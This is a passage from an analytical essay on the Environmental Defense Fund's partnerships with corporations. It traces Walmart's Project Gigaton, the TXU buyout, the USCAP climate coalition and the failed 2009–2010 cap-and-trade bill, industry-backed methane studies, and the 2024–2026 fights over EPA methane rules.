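Much of the total also has not been saved yet. Since 2017, Walmart has added up the savings that suppliers expect by 2030. Walmart executive Kathleen McLaughlin said in Environment+Energy Leader's *Walmart Hits Gigaton Emissions Avoidance Goal Early* (2024) that the projects "are expected to exceed" a billion tons. If a supplier closes a factory or abandons a project in 2026, some of the tons Walmart has already announced will never be saved.

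Suppliers report these numbers themselves. According to Net Zero Compare, a site that summarizes climate programs, Walmart reduces the figure by 20% when a supplier reports only an overall total through Walmart's own system. This reduction makes the estimate more cautious but doesn't verify it. Under the acid rain program, by contrast, monitors measured each plant's emissions, and EPA fined any utility that didn't hold enough allowances to cover them.

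In a post celebrating Project Gigaton's result, EDF conceded that the project relies on self-reported data, counts projected and avoided emissions, and credits Walmart with all the reductions a supplier reports. If a food company cuts emissions at a factory that also supplies other stores, Walmart can count the whole reduction. EDF had also helped with the method, so it was not an independent judge of the result.

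Planet Tracker found that Walmart's supply chain emissions rose 29% between 2019 and 2021, even after adjusting for changes in how the company calculated them. Walmart sold more during the pandemic, so its suppliers could have made real savings while their total emissions grew. But many of the projects save money by saving energy, and large suppliers had other reasons to do them. Project Gigaton probably led to some real cuts, but a billion tons is not a credible estimate of the cuts Walmart and EDF caused.

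### The TXU buyout

In 2007 EDF was fighting a plan by TXU, a Texas electricity company, to build 11 coal-burning units. Two private equity firms, KKR and TPG, wanted to buy TXU without inheriting that fight. After talks with EDF and NRDC, the firms agreed to drop eight of the units and to support a mandatory national limit on greenhouse gases. In return, the two environmental groups publicly endorsed the buyout. EDF later advertised its "central role" in the $45 billion deal in *To "Go Green," Companies Partner with Environmental Groups*.

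This was a much bigger concession than a packaging plan, and EDF won it because its opposition could have delayed the buyers and cost them money. EDF also gave up more, lending its name to a deal that let three large coal units go ahead and to a company that soon failed. The buyers had borrowed heavily for the purchase and were counting on high natural gas prices, which largely set the price of electricity in Texas. Gas prices fell, and the company, renamed Energy Future Holdings, filed for bankruptcy in 2014.

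EDF probably did prevent some of the eight coal plants. Cheap gas would have hurt new coal plants too, so TXU might eventually have canceled some of them anyway. But gas was still expensive until the middle of 2008, and by then TXU could have had several under construction.

### Whether competitors follow

Rome argues that partnerships work only where a company already has a compelling reason to change. Companies in the same industry have different customers, costs and reputations, so a deal that suits one may hurt another, and he concludes that no voluntary agreement can change a whole industry. He wants environmentalists to keep working with companies but to put more effort into changing the rules, through pollution taxes and performance standards that let companies choose their methods.

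Rome's best evidence comes from Walmart's competitors. Only Target announced a climate program for its supply chain, a much less ambitious pledge to get 80% of its suppliers to set goals. Costco resisted shareholders who asked it to press its suppliers, and Amazon's employees complained about how far behind the company was. Rome thinks both companies' supply chains are harder to manage than Walmart's, so trying to match Walmart would have put them at a disadvantage.

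Competitors sometimes follow quickly. When StarKist promised in April 1990 to sell only dolphin-safe tuna, Bumblebee and Chicken-of-the-Sea immediately did the same. The three sold almost 80% of the canned tuna in the United States. But Rome points out that activists had frightened the whole industry with a video of dead dolphins, that federal regulation was a strong possibility, and that the switch cost StarKist's competitors less than it cost StarKist. FedEx's rivals were under no such pressure and faced a 75% price premium.

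Rome's argument is a little too simple. After a company agrees to anything, one can say that it must already have had a reason. A partner can also point out savings that the company has missed, as EDF did with the garbage behind the counter at McDonald's. But once FedEx knew what hybrids cost, EDF had no way to make them worth buying.

Michael Vandenbergh and Jonathan Gilligan, whom Rome also discusses, defend voluntary deals much as the economist Thomas Lyon does, as a way to buy time while governments are deadlocked. EDF is more optimistic in its post on Project Gigaton. It argues that Walmart showed how a big buyer can get thousands of suppliers to act, at a time when most large companies with climate goals have no specific plan for meeting them. But EDF also says that "best practice must become standard practice," conceding that this had not happened yet.

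Alex Nichols-Vinueza reviewed the research and interviewed 27 EDF staff members for *Evaluating NGO-Corporate Partnership Effectiveness*, his master's project at Duke University. One of the broadest reviews he found, by Morgenstern and colleagues in 2007, concluded that voluntary environmental programs had modest effects at best compared with control groups. The control groups matter because companies that volunteer may have been improving already. The finding covers voluntary programs in general, so EDF's partnerships could have done better than average, but those with FedEx and Walmart offer little evidence that they did. Nichols-Vinueza, who had EDF's help with the project, concluded that the country would need new federal laws and that environmental groups should persuade their corporate partners to lobby for those laws.

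## The corporate climate coalition and the failed bill, 2007 to 2010

From 2006 to 2010, EDF tried to get big companies to lobby for a national limit on greenhouse gases. It joined other environmental groups and some of the country's largest polluters in the United States Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which outlined a cap-and-trade law modeled on the acid rain program. The House of Representatives passed a similar bill in June 2009. The Senate never voted on it, and Congress has still not capped carbon emissions.

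### What the members wanted

*The Too Polite Revolution*, by the journalists Bartosiewicz and Miley (2013), traces the coalition to talks that began in 2004 between Krupp, Jonathan Lash of the World Resources Institute and Jeffrey Immelt, the chief executive of General Electric. GE was the country's largest maker of wind turbines and stood to gain from a limit on carbon. USCAP went public in January 2007 and had 32 members by the end of 2008. Five were environmental groups: EDF, NRDC, the World Resources Institute, the Nature Conservancy and the Pew Center on Global Climate Change. The companies included DuPont, Dow Chemical, Alcoa, Caterpillar, BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips.

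EDF already knew two of the utilities well. Pacific Gas & Electric had dropped its coal and nuclear plans after EDF opposed them. Duke Energy ran 20 coal power plants, and its chief executive, Jim Rogers, had worked with Krupp on the acid rain law when Rogers headed another utility.

The environmental groups did not think they could pass a carbon cap by themselves. The Senate had voted down caps in 2003 and 2005, and the groups wanted allies who could sway Republicans and Democrats from coal states. The Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol writes in *Naming the Problem* (2013) that the groups "simply assumed" Republicans would follow the executives.

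The companies thought regulation was coming and wanted to help write it. "You're either at the table or on the menu," said Michael Parr of DuPont. They became more eager in April 2007, when the Supreme Court ruled that EPA could regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act. They preferred a single national market to EPA rules that might change with each president, or rules that differed by state.

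Kierán Suckling, who ran the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group outside the coalition, complained that USCAP's environmental members had negotiated with companies "when they weren't threatened." After the Supreme Court's ruling, the companies did face some threat, but EPA rules were still years away, whereas EDF could have delayed the TXU buyout almost immediately.

USCAP's staff met for what Parr called thousands of hours at a mediation firm in Washington, and every member had to agree to each point. Members agreed more easily on general principles than on actual bills. In 2008 only six of the companies and three of the environmental groups supported the main cap-and-trade bill in the Senate, which got 48 of the 60 votes it needed.

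### The blueprint and the House bill

USCAP published its 24-page *Blueprint for Legislative Action* on January 15, 2009, five days before Barack Obama became president. It proposed cutting the country's emissions by up to 80% from 2005 levels by 2050, with most of the cuts coming late. Companies would get many of their allowances free at first. They could also use offsets, which are credits for cutting emissions outside the cap, for example by planting trees. The National Wildlife Federation left the coalition before the blueprint came out because it thought it was too early to offer a compromise.

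Henry Waxman of California, who chaired the House energy committee, held a hearing on the blueprint the same day. He and Edward Markey of Massachusetts then wrote the American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman-Markey. It kept the blueprint's main features and added many concessions.

| What Waxman-Markey provided | Whom it was meant to win over |
|---|---|
| 85% of allowances free, most of them for electric utilities | Utilities and Democrats from coal states |
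| Two billion tons of offsets a year | Companies that wanted a cheaper way to comply |
| Limits on EPA and state regulation of carbon | Companies that wanted one national rule |
| 15% of allowances auctioned, with the proceeds going to low- and middle-income families | Households worried about energy bills |

Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace had cautiously welcomed the March draft but opposed the version negotiated in May. Greenpeace objected to "hundreds of billions of dollars in subsidies" for dirty industries. That was a fair complaint about who would get the money, and Obama had promised during the campaign to auction every allowance. But as in the acid rain program, giving allowances away did not raise the cap on emissions.

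The offsets could have done more harm. The United States emitted about seven billion tons of greenhouse gases in 2005, and the bill required cutting that by 17%, or about 1.2 billion tons, by 2020. If companies had bought all the offsets the bill allowed, they could have met the 2020 target without cutting their own emissions. This would have helped the climate as much as cutting their own emissions only if every offset stood for a real reduction that would not have happened otherwise, which is hard to check.

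The 2020 target, a 17% cut from 2005 emissions, was a large concession. USCAP's environmental members had entered the talks wanting emissions 25% to 40% below the 1990 level by 2020. Emissions in 2005 were nearly 20% higher than in 1990, so the target would only have returned them to about the 1990 level. A stronger target might have failed in the House, but the groups had given up most of what they wanted before the Senate began to bargain.

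Waxman settled each industry's number of allowances in talks with individual companies. Congressional staff told Bartosiewicz and Miley that environmental groups often "confuse access with influence," and that the groups had little say over the bill's contents once it was under consideration. EDF had more leverage in 1989, when it refused to support the acid rain bill without a cap and the White House conceded. In 2009 EDF called the House compromise a "breakthrough agreement," but some people in the groups that backed it later regretted how much it gave away.

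### The votes of 1990 and 2009

The House passed Waxman-Markey on June 26, 2009, by 219 to 212. Neither chamber had passed an economy-wide limit on carbon emissions before. Eight Republicans voted for the bill and 44 Democrats voted against it. The bill would have failed without the eight Republicans, so a bipartisan strategy did produce the margin of victory, though it is hard to say whether USCAP's companies influenced those votes. Obama had also spent days calling undecided members.

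Schmalensee and Stavins give the party breakdown for this vote and for the votes on the Clean Air Act in 1990.

| | Result | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 1990 | 89 to 11 | 91% | 87% |
| House, 1990 | 401 to 21 | 96% | 87% |
| House, 2009 | 219 to 212 | 83% | 4% |

Between the 1990 and 2009 House votes, support fell by 13 percentage points among Democrats and by 83 among Republicans. The bills differed. A Republican president proposed the 1990 law, which dealt with several kinds of air pollution, and its trading program applied mainly to power plants. A carbon cap would have raised energy prices throughout the economy. Still, legislators had moved from dividing mostly by region and by the fuels their states used in 1990 to dividing by party by 2009.

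Most of this change came before USCAP existed. The League of Conservation Voters scores members of Congress on their environmental votes. Skocpol calculates that the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average scores grew from 29 points in 1990 to 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. She asks why USCAP's leaders paid so little attention to scores that environmentalists had compiled themselves.

Choosing a market system did not help with Republicans either, even though Republican administrations had developed it. Chan and colleagues think cap-and-trade was "collateral damage" in a larger fight. Some opponents in Congress doubted that people were warming the climate, and more worried about cost, the role of government, and whether China and India would act. Congress spent little time comparing cap-and-trade with other ways of cutting emissions.

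### The bill in the Senate

Opponents began a campaign against "cap and tax" as soon as the House voted. That summer, activists from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, confronted Democrats at public meetings in their districts. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* calls the failure to fight back "a fateful mistake." The environmental groups' main public campaign, Clean Energy Works, did not start until after the House vote.

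A Senate committee approved a climate bill by Barbara Boxer of California in November 2009, but the committee's Republicans boycotted the vote. By then John Kerry, a Democrat, Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Joseph Lieberman, an independent, were working on another version. They offered Republicans more nuclear power, natural gas and offshore drilling in exchange for a cap on emissions. In January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown won a special election in Massachusetts, which left the Democrats needing at least one Republican vote to reach the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster.

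On April 20, 2010, a BP oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, which made offshore drilling a much less attractive concession to offer. Two days later Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, said he would take up immigration before climate, and Graham soon withdrew. Kerry and Lieberman published their bill without him and found no other Republican to support it. They also tried a version that covered only utilities, but Senate Democrats gave up on the effort on July 22.

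### Companies on both sides

Bartosiewicz and Miley found that many USCAP companies also belonged to trade associations that opposed climate legislation, such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the American Petroleum Institute. Their dues therefore helped support USCAP's opponents. Membership is weaker evidence of opposition to the bill than a donation to a campaign against it would be, since companies join trade associations for many reasons and do not agree with everything the associations do.

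Some members opposed the bill openly. Caterpillar withdrew its support on the day of the House vote because of how the bill treated manufacturers. ConocoPhillips opposed it because it wanted more allowances for oil refiners. Both companies and BP's American arm left USCAP in February 2010. Parr said that by then the remaining companies were lobbying "completely separately," and that the bill had become so complicated that DuPont could no longer tell what it would cost.

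Skocpol argues that this imbalance was built into the coalition. A company could bargain for a favorable bill inside USCAP while its trade association tried to kill it or weaken it further. She does not blame the executives, whose job was to protect their companies' profits. The environmental groups had no such fallback. If they had demanded tougher terms in public, the coalition would have collapsed, so they kept making concessions. Leaving would have been especially hard for Krupp, because he had built his career on the idea that bargains with business could protect the environment.

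The arrangement required very little of the companies because the bill never became law, so they did not have to cut any emissions under it. EDF had used up much of its bargaining position trying to get the bill passed.

### An inside bargain without a movement

Skocpol supports her argument by comparing the climate bill with the health reform that the same Congress passed in March 2010. In 2008 health reformers set up Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups that raised $47 million and organized in nearly every state. When Brown's election nearly stopped the health bill, these groups pressed Democrats in their own districts to pass it.

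Supporters of a carbon cap had more money but spent it on policy experts, negotiations and advertising. Clean Energy Works alone spent about $50 million on ads, while 1Sky, a grassroots climate coalition with 643 partner groups, raised only about $5 million in three years. In a May 2009 poll, just 24% of Americans could say that cap-and-trade had to do with the environment. That August, EDF was embarrassed when people learned it had advertised on Craigslist for activists at $90 a day.

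The comparison with health reform is useful but not very close. Democrats had wanted health reform for decades, and the Senate passed its health bill with 60 votes and no Republicans. Some coal-state Democrats were widely expected to vote against a carbon cap, so the climate bill needed Republican votes from the start. The health coalition's work in Democratic districts shows how to keep a party's own members behind a bill, but climate campaigners would also have had to win over Republicans who feared a primary challenge from the right. Congressional staff told Bartosiewicz and Miley that they doubted any amount of public support would have been enough.

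Bartosiewicz and Miley agree with much of Skocpol's diagnosis but give more weight to bad luck and timing. They point to the recession, the strength of the opposition, the Republicans' move to the right and Obama's decision to put health care first. They also fault the environmental groups for starting the Senate campaign too late and for counting on Obama to rescue it.

The Rockefeller Family Fund commissioned both reports, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *The Politics of America's Fight against Global Warming*. The fund had backed a rival approach called cap and dividend. This is a reason for some caution, although Bartosiewicz and Miley disclose it and say they had full editorial freedom.

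Senators Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins introduced the rival bill, which was 39 pages long, in December 2009. It would have auctioned every allowance and returned most of the money to the public, about $1,100 a year for a family of four. Betsy Taylor of 1Sky recalled Krupp telling her in 2008 that considering this idea "would be a disaster." Their commitment to the USCAP bargain made EDF and its allies hostile to a simpler policy that many voters might have liked, and they treated the bill as a distraction. But Collins was the bill's only Republican sponsor, and it too never came to a vote.

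### Whether any bill could have passed

Unemployment was already 7.2% when Obama took office, and it soon rose to around 9%. Nikki Roy of the Pew Center said that Congress had hardly ever passed a major environmental law in bad economic times. Skocpol replies that the recession did not stop the House from passing the climate bill, or Congress from passing health reform. California voters also rejected an oil-funded measure to block their state's climate law in November 2010, when the economy was still weak. The law's defenders had the support of more than 130 community groups, but they also outspent the other side by nearly three to one in a fairly liberal state.

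Industry opposition to the climate bill was fierce, and oil and gas companies spent a record $175 million on lobbying in 2009. But the health care industry spent $263 million in the first half of that year alone, and health reform passed. Part of the health care industry, however, expected to gain from the reform because it would require people to buy insurance.

Others blamed Obama, and Skocpol heard almost the same complaints about him from people who had worked on health reform. She points out that he lobbied House members on climate months before he lobbied them on health. His chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, kept telling the environmental groups to bring him some Republicans, and they never could.

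The Senate's 60-vote rule is a stronger explanation. Budget bills can avoid it through a procedure called reconciliation, which requires only 51 votes. The journalist Eric Pooley, who later joined EDF, reported in *The Climate War* that Reid raised this possibility with Krupp and Rogers in March 2009, and that they talked him out of it. Their advice probably made no difference, because in April more than two dozen Democrats voted with Republicans to rule out reconciliation for climate legislation, as Skocpol reported in *Learning from the cap and trade debate* (2013). That vote makes it hard to believe the blogger Joe Romm's claim that there were 51 votes for a cap and that Obama could have forced the Senate to use reconciliation.

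Pooley defended USCAP by arguing that a loss can come from poor execution instead of a bad plan. Larry Schweiger of the National Wildlife Federation was more fatalistic. According to Harvard Magazine, he said he had known in 2010 that the time was not right, but that the climate could not wait.

Better evidence would come from comparing legislators who faced similar pressures. If the campaign's problem was a lack of organizing, members from coal-dependent districts with strong local climate groups should have been more likely to vote yes than members from similar districts without them. If USCAP's theory was right, legislators with a large USCAP employer in their district should have been more willing to support the bill than others in the same party. Neither report makes these comparisons. Polarization fits the voting figures best, and it would have been a serious obstacle for any campaign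 in 2010. Skocpol is more persuasive about why USCAP failed to see that obstacle and why it had no other plan when Republican support did not come.

### The 2022 law and its partial repeal

Democrats in Congress passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, through reconciliation in August 2022. The vice president broke a tie in the Senate, making the vote 51 to 50, and no Republican in either chamber supported the bill. This fits the view that polarization and the 60-vote rule had stopped the earlier bill. But the new law mostly offered tax credits for things like wind power, solar power and electric cars. It had no cap on carbon, so its passage is not evidence that a cap could have passed with 51 votes in 2010.

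The 2022 law also counts against the idea that inside bargaining cannot work, because its final terms came out of private talks between Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia. But activists had spent much of the previous decade making climate a priority for Democratic voters, as Skocpol had urged, so Schumer had the backing of a party that wanted a deal.

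In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to repeal much of the law. They ended the tax credits for electric cars and began to phase out those for wind and solar power. The Senate vote was again 51 to 50, with no Democrats in favor. Skocpol had written that a big reform is hard to undo once it is law, and the health law did survive a repeal attempt in 2017. The climate credits had powerful business supporters, including companies building factories in Republican districts. Some House Republicans asked their leaders to keep the credits, but nearly all of them then voted for the repeal.

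## Working with gas companies on fracking and methane, 2011 to 2026

In 2011, a year after the climate bill died in the Senate, EDF began a series of studies of how much methane the American gas industry leaked. Drillers were extracting large amounts of gas from shale by hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, pumping water, sand and chemicals deep underground to break up the rock. The gas was cheap, and power companies were burning it instead of coal. EDF needed the gas companies' permission to find out whether this switch helped the climate.

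### How leaks cancel the benefit of gas

A gas power plant emits about half as much carbon dioxide as a coal plant. But natural gas is mostly methane, which warms the climate far more than carbon dioxide does if it escapes unburned. Inside Climate News' *Landmark Paper Underestimated Methane Leaks from Gas Production, Study Says* reports that a ton of methane causes 86 times as much warming as a ton of carbon dioxide over 20 years, and 34 times as much over a century. The ratio falls because methane leaves the atmosphere sooner than carbon dioxide does.

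Suppose a company produces 100 tons of methane. If all of it reaches the power plant, burning it produces 275 tons of carbon dioxide. If 3 tons leak on the way, burning the other 97 produces about 267 tons, and over 20 years the leak warms the climate as much as another 258 tons would. The total nearly doubles, which eliminates almost all of gas's climate advantage over coal. Over a century, the same leak is equivalent to only 102 tons, and gas still warms the climate much less than coal. The comparison depends on the leak rate and on how much weight is given to the next few decades.

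The University of Texas cites a fuller calculation, in which replacing coal power with an efficient gas plant helps the climate immediately if less than 2.9% of the gas leaks. For trucks that switch from diesel to gas, the limit is 0.9%. Estimates of the actual leak rate ranged from 1% to 8%, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *FAQ About the University of Texas Methane Study*, and relied heavily on a 1996 report that predated the shale boom.

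### The terms of access

Independent scientists had mostly collected their data on public land near the wells, the Center for Public Integrity reported. To find out which valve or pump was leaking, they needed the well owner's permission to get close to the equipment. EDF approached companies that had already worked with it or with the University of Texas. Nine joined the first study: Anadarko, BG Group, Chevron, Encana, Pioneer, Shell, Southwestern Energy, Talisman and XTO, a subsidiary of ExxonMobil. EDF then asked David Allen, a chemical engineer at the university, to lead the study.

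EDF required the companies to let academic scientists control the research, submit it for peer review and publish all the data. EDF took no money from the companies, as in its earlier partnerships, but they paid 90% of the study's $2.3 million cost. They also commented on drafts, though the university had the final say.

Between 2007 and 2010, the Sierra Club accepted more than $25 million from the gas producer Chesapeake Energy for the club's campaign against coal. Many members learned of this only in 2012, when Time reported it. The club's new director said in Kirkland (2012), *'Big Green' groups walk a tightrope between anti-frackers, regulators*, that its leaders and members had never openly debated the donations. EDF's arrangement was at least public, but opponents of fracking still disliked it, and the filmmaker Josh Fox called EDF "a rogue organization."

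### The 2013 study

*Measurements of methane emissions at natural gas production sites* (Allen et al., 2013) covered 150 production sites with 489 wells, plus 40 separate operations such as clearing liquid from a well. The most closely watched results came from 27 well completions, during which fluid flows back up a newly fractured well for hours or weeks and brings gas with it. EPA had assumed that an average completion released 81 metric tons of methane, but the measured average was 1.7.

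Eighteen of the 27 completions used equipment that captured or burned the gas, which cut potential emissions by 99%. The other nine wells had little gas to release. The low average therefore showed that the equipment worked, but it was much weaker evidence of what productive wells emitted without it.

Leaks and pneumatic devices, which run on gas pressure and vent some of the gas as they work, emitted more than EPA had estimated. Allen and colleagues calculated that gas production released 2.3 million metric tons of methane a year in total, or 0.42% of the gas produced. This total was about 10% below EPA's. But only 957,000 tons of it came from scaling up their own measurements. They took the remaining 58% from EPA's inventory, so that part of their estimate necessarily matched EPA's.

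The main objection was that the companies had volunteered and had helped to choose what the team measured. Typically a company supplied a list of sites near a scheduled completion, and the team visited as many as it had time for. The team chose sites at random only on the Gulf Coast, where it had hundreds to choose from. Bruce Baizel of Earthworks, an environmental group, told the Center for Public Integrity that companies that volunteer tend to be careful, and that the results were "the best case scenario." EDF says in its own FAQ that the researchers did not know whether the nine companies were representative of all producers.

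Later work strengthened this objection. Omara, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues found in *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites* (2022) that the least productive sites supplied only 6% of the country's oil and gas but emitted roughly half of all the methane from well sites. The nine volunteers were medium-sized and large companies that owned 12% of American gas wells and produced 16% of the gas, so their wells were more productive than average.

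The Texas Tribune (2013) reported that supporters of the industry used the study to argue that fracking was overregulated, while opponents dismissed it as industry-funded. EDF instead concluded that EPA had been right to require controls on completions and should now regulate leaks and pneumatic devices too.

### The faulty sampler

Touché Howard, a consultant who had developed the technology behind the study's main measuring instrument, thought the instrument had failed. It had one sensor for low concentrations of gas and another for high ones. When the gas contained relatively little methane, the second sensor sometimes did not switch on, so a big leak registered as a small one. In tests by Howard and a colleague, two of the instruments showed concentrations of 1% to 6% when the true figures were between 7% and 73%.

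In *University of Texas study underestimates national methane emissions* (2015), Howard argued that a faulty sensor had affected the measurements in Allen's study. Large leaks were seven to nine times as common at sites where the gas was more than 91% methane, although the composition of gas has little effect on how fast it leaks. Allen replied that regulations and other conditions differed between regions. When Howard left out the Rocky Mountains, where Colorado's rules were strict, large leaks were still four times as common at the high-methane sites, which is hard to explain without a faulty sensor.

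Howard said that Allen's team had "stonewalled" him. The university had asked him to sign a nondisclosure agreement before he saw the raw data. He signed it, but said the university never did. Allen denied that the university had been unwilling. Steven Hamburg, EDF's chief scientist, would not discuss the instrument and told Inside Climate News that the only question was "whether the emissions are too high, or way too high." That was a weak answer, since EDF had promised open data. But the criticism came from inside the project, since Howard was also working on several of EDF's other studies.

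### The 2018 estimate

The series grew to 16 projects costing $18 million. *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2018) combined their results with other research. EDF scientists led the paper, and foundations and federal agencies funded it. Its 24 authors included both Allen and Amy Townsend-Small, who had written an earlier paper with Howard on the faulty sampler.

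Alvarez and colleagues relied mainly on measurements of whole facilities. Researchers stood or drove downwind of a site and measured its total emissions, usually with little or no warning to the operator. The team then scaled up these results and checked them against measurements from flights over nine producing areas, which together supplied about a third of the country's gas. The two estimates differed by 11%, well within the margin of error.

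They estimated that the industry had emitted 13 million metric tons of methane in 2015, about 60% more than EPA's 8.1 million.

| | Allen and colleagues, 2013 | Alvarez and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What the estimate covers | Gas production | Oil and gas, from the well to local distribution |
| Main method | Measuring individual pieces of equipment with the owner's consent | Measuring whole sites from downwind, then checking from aircraft |
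| Methane per year | 2.3 million metric tons | 13 million metric tons, 7.6 million of it from production |
| Share of gas produced | 0.42% | 2.3% |
| Compared with EPA | About 10% lower | About 60% higher |

The percentages in the table cover different things. When Allen's team added EPA's estimates for pipelines and the rest of the supply chain, its figure rose to 1.3%, which is fairer to compare with the 2018 figure of 2.3%. The 2018 figure also includes methane from oil wells but is calculated as a share of gas output alone. *Methane by the Numbers* (Johnson, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) warns that simple loss rates like this can mislead where companies produce oil and gas together.

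Alvarez and colleagues think that equipment surveys underestimate emissions because they miss malfunctions. For example, if 96 of 100 sites each leak one kilogram of methane an hour, and the other four have stuck tank hatches and each leak 50, the total is 296 kilograms an hour. A team that visits ten sites at random will miss all four bad ones about two times in three, and will then estimate a total of 100. A plane flying over the area would measure all 296.

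An aerial infrared survey of about 8,000 sites found large plumes at roughly 4% of them, and 90% of the plumes came from the hatches and vents of storage tanks. Allen's team had not analyzed emissions from permanent tanks because reaching the vents would have required a lift at every site. Workers may also fix problems when they know a measurement team is coming. *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions* (Zavala-Araiza, Alvarez and colleagues, 2017) found that the emissions from every component in Texas added up to only two thirds of what measurements of whole sites had shown. Alvarez and colleagues did not think the sampler fault Howard reported could explain a gap this large.

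The 2.3% leak rate was still below 2.9%, the limit for gas to have an immediate benefit over coal. But leaks on that scale roughly double the warming from gas over 20 years, so gas kept little of its near-term advantage.

The research as a whole kept its independence. EDF published an estimate that hurt the industry's case for gas, working with the scientist whose earlier study the industry had welcomed. But the companies' consent affected the 2013 study, and for several years opponents of new rules could cite its low figure. Researchers learned from site visits which devices leaked and what stopped the leaks. The more accurate total depended mostly on measurements that operators had little or no chance to prepare for.

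### The Center for Sustainable Shale Development

EDF also helped set voluntary standards for drillers. In March 2013 Chevron, Shell, CONSOL Energy and EQT joined several foundations and environmental groups in opening the Center for Sustainable Shale Development in Pittsburgh. It had 15 standards for air and water pollution, and outside auditors would certify companies that met them. Krupp sat on the board with executives from all four companies, which helped pay for the center.

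That May, 67 groups, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, sent Krupp an open letter, reproduced in Earthworks' *A joint letter castigating EDF*. They said that nothing about shale gas was sustainable and accused EDF of greenwashing, or making companies look environmentally responsible without a matching change in what they did. They objected that one standard let drillers keep waste fluid in open, lined pits, though closed tanks were safer, and that another let them withhold the names of chemicals as trade secrets. They also said that the center had apparently not consulted people who lived near the wells, and that regulation would protect the public better.

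Krupp replied in *Grassroots Greens Challenge Environmental Defense Fund on Fracking* (Sheppard, 2013) that fracking was going to happen, so EDF had to protect the people living near it in every way it could. He said the center would never be "a substitute for effective regulation" but could build momentum toward it. Many of the groups wanted no fracking at all, so no standard would have satisfied them. But their complaints about pits and trade secrets were reasonable even for someone who accepted that drilling would continue.

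The center achieved little. Marcellus Drilling News' *Center for Responsible Shale Development has NOT Folded Its Tent* (2018) counted four certified companies: Chevron, Shell, CONSOL and EQT, the same four that had helped create the center. PennFuture, a founding environmental group, was no longer a partner. The center had replaced "Sustainable" in its name with "Responsible," and in 2018 it lost its director. It held a conference at Carnegie Mellon University in January 2020 and seems to have become inactive after that.

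This is the EDF venture with the gas industry that best fits the charge of co-optation. The companies got an environmental group's name on standards they had helped write, and no other drillers followed. But EDF kept demanding regulation, and in Colorado it was already negotiating a rule that would bind every producer.

### Colorado's methane rules

In February 2014 Colorado became the first state to directly regulate methane from oil and gas. Governor John Hickenlooper had asked companies and environmental groups to work out the rules together. The final rules followed recommendations from EDF and three of the state's largest producers, Anadarko, Encana and Noble Energy. Anadarko and Encana had also paid for the Texas study.

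Companies now had to look for leaks, typically with infrared cameras, and repair them. They had to inspect the largest sources every month and replace some of the worst equipment. The Environmental Defense Fund's *In Colorado, a breakthrough for cleaner air and safer climate* forecast that the rules would prevent more than 100,000 tons of methane emissions a year.

Colorado's main oil and gas trade group fought the leak inspections, according to AlterNet (2014). The three producers had several reasons to break with it. They could not sell gas that leaked, and a Noble executive said in Shogren (2014), *Colorado Becomes First State To Restrict Methane Emissions*, that the gas industry had to deal with methane to compete with coal on climate. Five Colorado communities had also recently banned fracking. Dan Grossman, who negotiated for EDF, said that this opposition "really wore down industry"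 and made companies want a victory that would restore public confidence. As with McDonald's, protests by others had made EDF's offer more attractive.

Colorado's 2014 inspection program left out smaller wells that were prone to leaks, and EDF called it outdated for that reason when the state tightened its rules in December 2021. Omara and colleagues soon showed how much such wells matter. Still, EPA based part of its 2021 proposal for national rules on the Colorado program, which gave the program much more influence than the shale center ever had.

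### MethaneSAT and the trend in leaks

The later studies had shown the value of measuring methane without the operator's help, and a satellite can do that anywhere. Krupp announced in 2018 that EDF would build one, called MethaneSAT, to map methane from oil and gas fields around the world and make the results public. It went into orbit in March 2024, and EDF lost contact with it in June 2025.

Satellite and ground measurements show mixed progress in reducing methane emissions. *Observation-derived 2010-2019 trends in methane emissions and intensities* reports that American producers released steadily less methane per unit of gas after 2010, but their total emissions surged after 2017 because they produced so much more. The decline per unit began three years before EDF published its first study, so EDF's research cannot have started it. Companies could sell the gas they saved, and from October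 2012 EPA required them to capture or burn the gas from new fractured wells.

The findings may have sped up the improvement, especially where EDF used them to argue for rules, but that effect is hard to separate from the others. No company had promised to cut its emissions in exchange for taking part in the Texas study.

### The federal rule and its rollback

The first Trump administration repealed Obama-era federal methane limits, and Congress overturned the repeal in 2021. In 2024 the Biden administration adopted a broader rule that limited leaks, venting and flaring at new and existing oil and gas sites.

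Some of EDF's former partners had defended federal limits during the first repeal. EDF's *Trump EPA Attempts to Erase Methane Rules for Oil and Gas Industry* said that several leading oil and gas companies wanted EPA to keep or strengthen its standards. Shell and ExxonMobil, which had both backed the Texas study, said so publicly. They had reason to worry that leaks would discredit gas as a cleaner fuel, and large companies can usually afford inspections more easily than small ones.

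Few former partners appear to have defended the 2024 rule in the same way. Two trade associations, including the American Petroleum Institute, asked EPA to reconsider it in May 2024, soon after it came out. Chevron, Shell and ExxonMobil all belong to the institute, so some companies were on both sides, as they had been in the climate coalition.

The second Trump administration began by postponing the rule. In July 2025 EPA extended the compliance deadlines, and in November it finalized an 18-month delay for many requirements. When the agency abandoned most climate regulation in February 2026, it still planned to keep methane limits, with changes the industry had requested. Chemnick (2026), in *The awkward exception in EPA's climate repeal*, noted that Congress had explicitly told EPA to regulate methane from oil and gas. In April EPA loosened parts of the rule, by more than it had first proposed,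 according to Harvard EELP (2026), an environmental law program. EDF sued in June.

The administration went further in October, when EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, told a closed meeting of New Mexico's oil and gas association that the agency would weaken the limits on existing sites, which he called "unworkable." NRDC (2026) replied that only the worst companies were failing to comply. If so, most producers were already checking for leaks, and the change would mainly help the ones that weren't. NPR's *Trump says he's ending restrictions on climate-warming methane from oil drilling* (2026) reported that Trump told a campaign rally in Texas on October 27 that he was "terminating" the rule. But to repeal the rule, EPA has to publish a proposal, take public comments and issue a final rule, which EDF can then challenge in court.

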